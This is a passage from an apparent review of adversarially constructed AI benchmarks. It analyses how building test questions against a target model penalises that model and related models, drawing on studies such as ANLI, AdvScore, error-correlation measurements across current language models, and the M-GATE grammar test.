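This correction works only if the builders leave the mix of questions within each difficulty level unchanged. They may include more hard questions, but those must be a random sample of the hard questions in the pool. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets, measuring difficulty by the average error of many earlier models. For one dataset, CIFAR10, a simple neural network scored 26.6% on the adversarial set. The correction estimated that the network would score 33.6% on the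 original distribution, and it actually scored 33.8%.

The estimate was worse when they also balanced the number of hard images in each category, which changed the mix within levels. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, the corrected estimate was 78.8%, while the actual score was 75.0%. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of two leading models.

Selecting a single model's errors breaks the condition more severely. If target A and another model M each answer 60 of 100 hard questions correctly, and the builders keep only the 40 that A missed, A's accuracy on hard questions falls from 60% to zero. M's accuracy stays at about 60% if its errors are unrelated to A's, but it falls if the two models tend to miss the same questions. A also scores zero at every other difficulty level, so reweighting the levels cannot recover its true score, and the correction would leave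 the target penalty in place.

The correction is also harder to apply to model-in-the-loop collection, because the writers invent questions as they go and there may be no original pool whose proportions could be restored. Benchmark builders who want to use the correction would do better to measure difficulty with a large group of earlier models that excludes the models they intend to rank, and then sample at random within each difficulty level.

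### Using human answers to find outdated sets

Human answers can show whether an adversarial set is still adversarial after models improve. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose AdvScore to measure this. They first fit a statistical model in which each person or AI model has a skill β, and each question has a difficulty θ and a value γ for how sharply it separates strong from weak answerers. The chance of a correct answer is σ(γ(β − θ)), where σ converts any number into a probability. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

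AdvScore starts from the gap between a skilled person's and a skilled model's chances of answering a question correctly. The score is lower when expert humans differ in their chances of getting the question right, which may mean the question is ambiguous, and higher when the question distinguishes well between stronger and weaker answerers. A positive average means the set is still harder for models than for people.

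Sung and colleagues applied it to four sets using ten language models. Their own question-answering set, AdvQA, scored 0.31. An older one, TrickMe, has fallen sharply since 2020, to 0.13. FM2 and Bamboogle scored −0.07 and −0.21. Both have been negative since 2022, so skilled models now do better on them than skilled people.

A high AdvScore doesn't show that a set ranks models fairly, though. AdvScore compares skilled people with skilled models as groups, and a set can be hard for models in general while being especially hard for its target. The γ values don't show this bias either, because the method estimates each model's skill from its answers to the same questions. If a set unfairly lowers its target's score, the method will tend to underestimate the target's skill.

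## How far the penalty spreads beyond the target model

Critics and defenders agree that a target model's score on an evaluation set built against it is almost no guide to its ability. They disagree about whether models related to the target also lose points unfairly, and whether changes in rank on such sets reflect bias or chance.

### Retrained copies and close rivals

Part of the penalty is specific to one trained copy of the target model, so a developer could avoid that part by retraining the same model. Bartolo and colleagues, whose writers composed separate sets of questions against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original models scored 0.0% exact match (the share of answers identical to the reference answer) on their own development questions by construction, but the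 retrained copies averaged 19.7% for BERT and 15.7% for RoBERTa.

Comparing BERT and RoBERTa on questions written against each target helps show whether the rest of the penalty depends on model family. The table gives F1 scores, which allow partial credit for overlapping words. The first three columns of figures are for models trained only on SQuAD, an ordinary reading-comprehension dataset. The last column is for models also trained on questions written against all three targets.

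| Questions written against | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead | RoBERTa's lead after training on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (SQuAD) | 86.9 | 86.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| BiDAF | 60.5 | 64.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| BERT | 35.9 | 43.5 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa | 28.9 | 26.7 | −2.2 | −1.5 |

RoBERTa leads BERT on the questions written to fool BiDAF, the most useful reference point because it is neither of the two models being compared. Its lead doubles on questions written to fool BERT, but it trails on those written to fool RoBERTa. It still trails there after training on all the data, scoring 52.7 to BERT's 54.2. RoBERTa led on the BiDAF and BERT questions and trailed on its own under all nine training mixtures that Bartolo and colleagues tried. They suggest that each class of model may have its own weaknesses.

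The test sets are too small for the reversal to be strong evidence. With 1,000 questions in each set, the gap between two F1 scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so RoBERTa's deficit of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. Repeating the comparison on the same questions with different training data does little to reduce this uncertainty. The shift in RoBERTa's lead from 7.6 to −2.2 points is more convincing, at just over three standard errors. After training on all the data, the shift is only 4.4 points, which chance could produce. We would also expect some narrowing without any bias, because the questions written against RoBERTa are harder, and harder questions reduce the differences between scores.

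BiDAF, by far the weakest of the three models, came last on every set. RoBERTa's penalty for being the target was too small to put BiDAF ahead of it.

### ANLI's rounds as a test of ranking

Nie and colleagues report ANLI results that allow a similar comparison, since BERT was the target in round 1 and RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3. They also tested XLNet, which has a different architecture and was never a target. "All data" below includes the training portions of all three ANLI rounds.

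| Model and training data | Round 1 (target: BERT) | Round 2 (target: RoBERTa) | Round 3 (target: RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT, all data | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet, all data | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa, all data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

On the ordinary tests, RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI beats BERT by 92.6% to 91.3% on SNLI and by 90.8% to 86.7% on MNLI, but it scores lower than BERT on adversarial rounds 2 and 3. The test sets for the three rounds have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions, and the standard error of the gap between two scores combines their individual errors.

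| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT over RoBERTa, round 2, SNLI and MNLI | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| BERT over RoBERTa, round 3, SNLI and MNLI | 6.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| RoBERTa over XLNet, round 1, all data | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| XLNet over RoBERTa, round 2, all data | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| XLNet over RoBERTa, round 3, all data | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Only one of the four reversals, BERT's lead over RoBERTa on round 3, clearly exceeds noise by the usual threshold of about two standard errors. XLNet's lead on round 3 falls just short. The standard errors are probably a little too large, because they were calculated as if the two models' results were independent, although both models answered the same questions.

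XLNet's position relative to RoBERTa still changes by more than chance would explain. XLNet trails by 6.2 points on round 1 and leads by about 3 on rounds 2 and 3 together, a swing of roughly 9 points with a standard error of 2.5. New kinds of text cannot fully explain the swing, because rounds 1 and 2 both drew on Wikipedia and the swing between them is 8 points, with a standard error of 3. However, greater difficulty could have erased RoBERTa's lead, so only XLNet's 3-point lead on rounds 2 and 3 is evidence of a target penalty.

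With all the training data, RoBERTa also moves back ahead of BERT, but by less than a point on each of the two rounds. It leads BERT by 5 points on MNLI with the same training, so this is far from a full recovery. But these rounds may be poor tests for comparing the models at all, because RoBERTa gained little from reading the passages. A version that saw only the hypothesis, without the passage it was supposed to follow from, scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, and seeing the passage added about 2 points.

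### Scores below chance

RoBERTa's 22.1% on round 3 is about eight standard errors below the 33% expected from guessing. A score that low means the model is systematically choosing wrong labels, because the writers found wording that pushes it towards them.

The RoBERTa models that did this were not all copies of the target. The round 3 targets, which had trained on five collections of data, including ANLI's first two rounds, scored 20.4%. Versions trained on fewer of these collections scored between 22.0% and 22.4%. On this round, then, the penalty was almost as large for models that shared the targets' pretrained base but had learned the task from different data. Nie and colleagues also conclude that the writers had found weaknesses of the model class.

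BERT was also about three standard errors below chance on both rounds that targeted RoBERTa, so some of the misleading wording evidently worked on it too. Defenders of adversarial collection want a test to expose this kind of failure, and both models may deserve a lower score. But the writers never searched as hard for wording that misled BERT as they did for wording that misled RoBERTa.

### Doubtful questions and stronger targets

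A target can also lose points on questions whose official answer is debatable, and the proportion of such questions seems to be higher for stronger targets. Bartolo and colleagues gave every development and test question to three more people and counted it as answerable if at least one of them matched the writer's answer.

| Target | Answerable questions | Human F1 on the test set |
|---|---|---|
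| BiDAF | 87.95% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 85.41% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 82.63% | 73.7 |

Bartolo and colleagues discarded the unanswerable questions, but a question could stay in the test even if two of the three people disagreed with its answer. They meant this rule to make the three sets comparable, but note that it can also remove valid questions that are simply hard.

In ANLI, the share of the target model's apparent errors that other people did not confirm rose from about 38% in round 1 to about half in rounds 2 and 3. A stronger model makes fewer real mistakes, so bad questions account for a larger share of its apparent ones. Phang and colleagues found a similar effect in filtered sets, where filtering with a stronger target left questions that annotators agreed on less.

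Doubtful questions cannot explain most of the difficulty, though. Between the BiDAF and RoBERTa sets, human F1 fell by 4.8 points, while the F1 of a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD fell by 37.6. Strict checking also seems to keep doubtful examples rare. A linguist who examined 500 development examples from each ANLI round found ambiguous or debatable labels in only 3% to 4%, and the proportion did not rise in later rounds. Builders who target today's models need checks at least this strict.

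### Do current models share their developers' errors?

BERT and RoBERTa came from different laboratories and learned from different collections of text. Today's large language models may have more in common, which would spread the penalty more evenly. The error-overlap formula, which gives a model's score on the target's errors, turns this into a measurable question. If the target and another model M have the same accuracy on the original pool, the formula becomes:

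**score of M = accuracy × (1 − ρ)**

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured ρ for 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, ρ averaged 0.402 for models from the same developer and 0.380 for models from different developers. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the averages were 0.528 and 0.459. In a separate experiment, repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80.

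Suppose that the target and the other model each get 80% of a pool right. The formula then predicts the following scores on the target's errors:

- 16% for a fresh set of answers from the target itself, using ρ = 0.80
- 48% for a model from the same developer, using the MMLU-Pro figure
- 50% for a model from another developer

The predicted family penalty is therefore about 2 points, or about 6 points on the easier mixture, where both models score 90%. Most of the overlap is common to all the models, presumably because some questions are hard for all of them, and only a small part is specific to models in the same family.

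A penalty of this size could still reorder close competitors. On the easier mixture, if the target gets 90% right, a relative that gets 92% would roughly tie with an unrelated model that gets 90%. On MMLU-Pro, with the target at 80%, a relative at 85% would tie with an unrelated model at 84%. These are rough predictions. Chen's MMLU-Pro figures come from 200 questions, so a difference of 0.022 between two correlations could be due to chance. Detecting a penalty of 2 points between two models would require an adversarial set of about 5,000 questions.

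In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on HELM, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face.

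Agreement also rose with accuracy. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, a far larger effect than sharing a developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If strong models also fail on the same questions, a set built against one of them will lower the scores of its strongest rivals, whoever made them, more than those of weaker models with unusual errors. Kim and colleagues' main measure doesn't establish this, because it covers only questions that both models failed, where a benchmark usually gives neither model credit even if their wrong answers differ.

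Forecasting is an extreme case of models from different developers making similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while those among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If errors were that correlated on an adversarially constructed test, the penalty would lower nearly every model's score and leave their ranking largely unchanged.

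Grouping models by developer may be the wrong way to identify families. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts in pairs. Two models count as similar if the compressor finds more shared patterns in their text than the mix of characters alone would produce. On ten separate benchmarks, agreement on wrong answers beyond chance (where 1 is complete agreement) fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. The link remained after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. It was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, which is itself a filtered set.

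Ovcharov's experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target included one other Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models saw only the answer options, Sonnet chose the same option as Haiku 42% of the time. Nine of the eleven models from other developers agreed with Haiku more often than Sonnet did, and Mistral's Pixtral Large agreed most often, at 53%. A rule that treated only Anthropic's models as related to Haiku would have missed the models that agreed with Haiku most.

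### A direct test on a current benchmark

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) measured the family penalty on a finished test. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, and models had to judge whether each contained an error. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five target models misjudged it: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers left the developers' flagship models off this panel so that the test would not depend on the flagships' weaknesses.

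The penalty for a family was estimated by re-scoring all the models on sentences that would have qualified without the vote of that family's panel member, then measuring how much the family gained relative to the other models. Scores run from −1 to 1, where guessing scores 0, and the best model on the full test reached only 0.36.

| Family | Relative gain without its panel member's vote |
|---|---|
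| Meta | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek | +0.07 |
| xAI | +0.07 |
| Google | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | −0.01 |

A gain of 0.07 corresponds to roughly 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, which is within the range that Chen's correlations predict for a single target, although one might have expected a panel with a two-of-five rule to dilute the penalty further. The re-scoring does not remove all of the penalty, because the builders chose the final sentences partly by how many panel members each sentence had fooled, and that count included the family's own member.

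The penalty also affected models that weren't on the panel. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 lost points because Grok 4.1 Fast was on it. Google's and OpenAI's models, which lead the grammar ranking, showed no material effect, so the penalty doesn't explain which models came first. It could affect lower positions, because a loss of 0.07 is a fifth of the distance between guessing and the best score. Burkert and colleagues don't establish why these two families weren't materially affected. GPT-4o is much older than OpenAI's leading models and may no longer share many of their errors, but that explanation fits Google less well, since its panel member was a recent Gemini 3 model.
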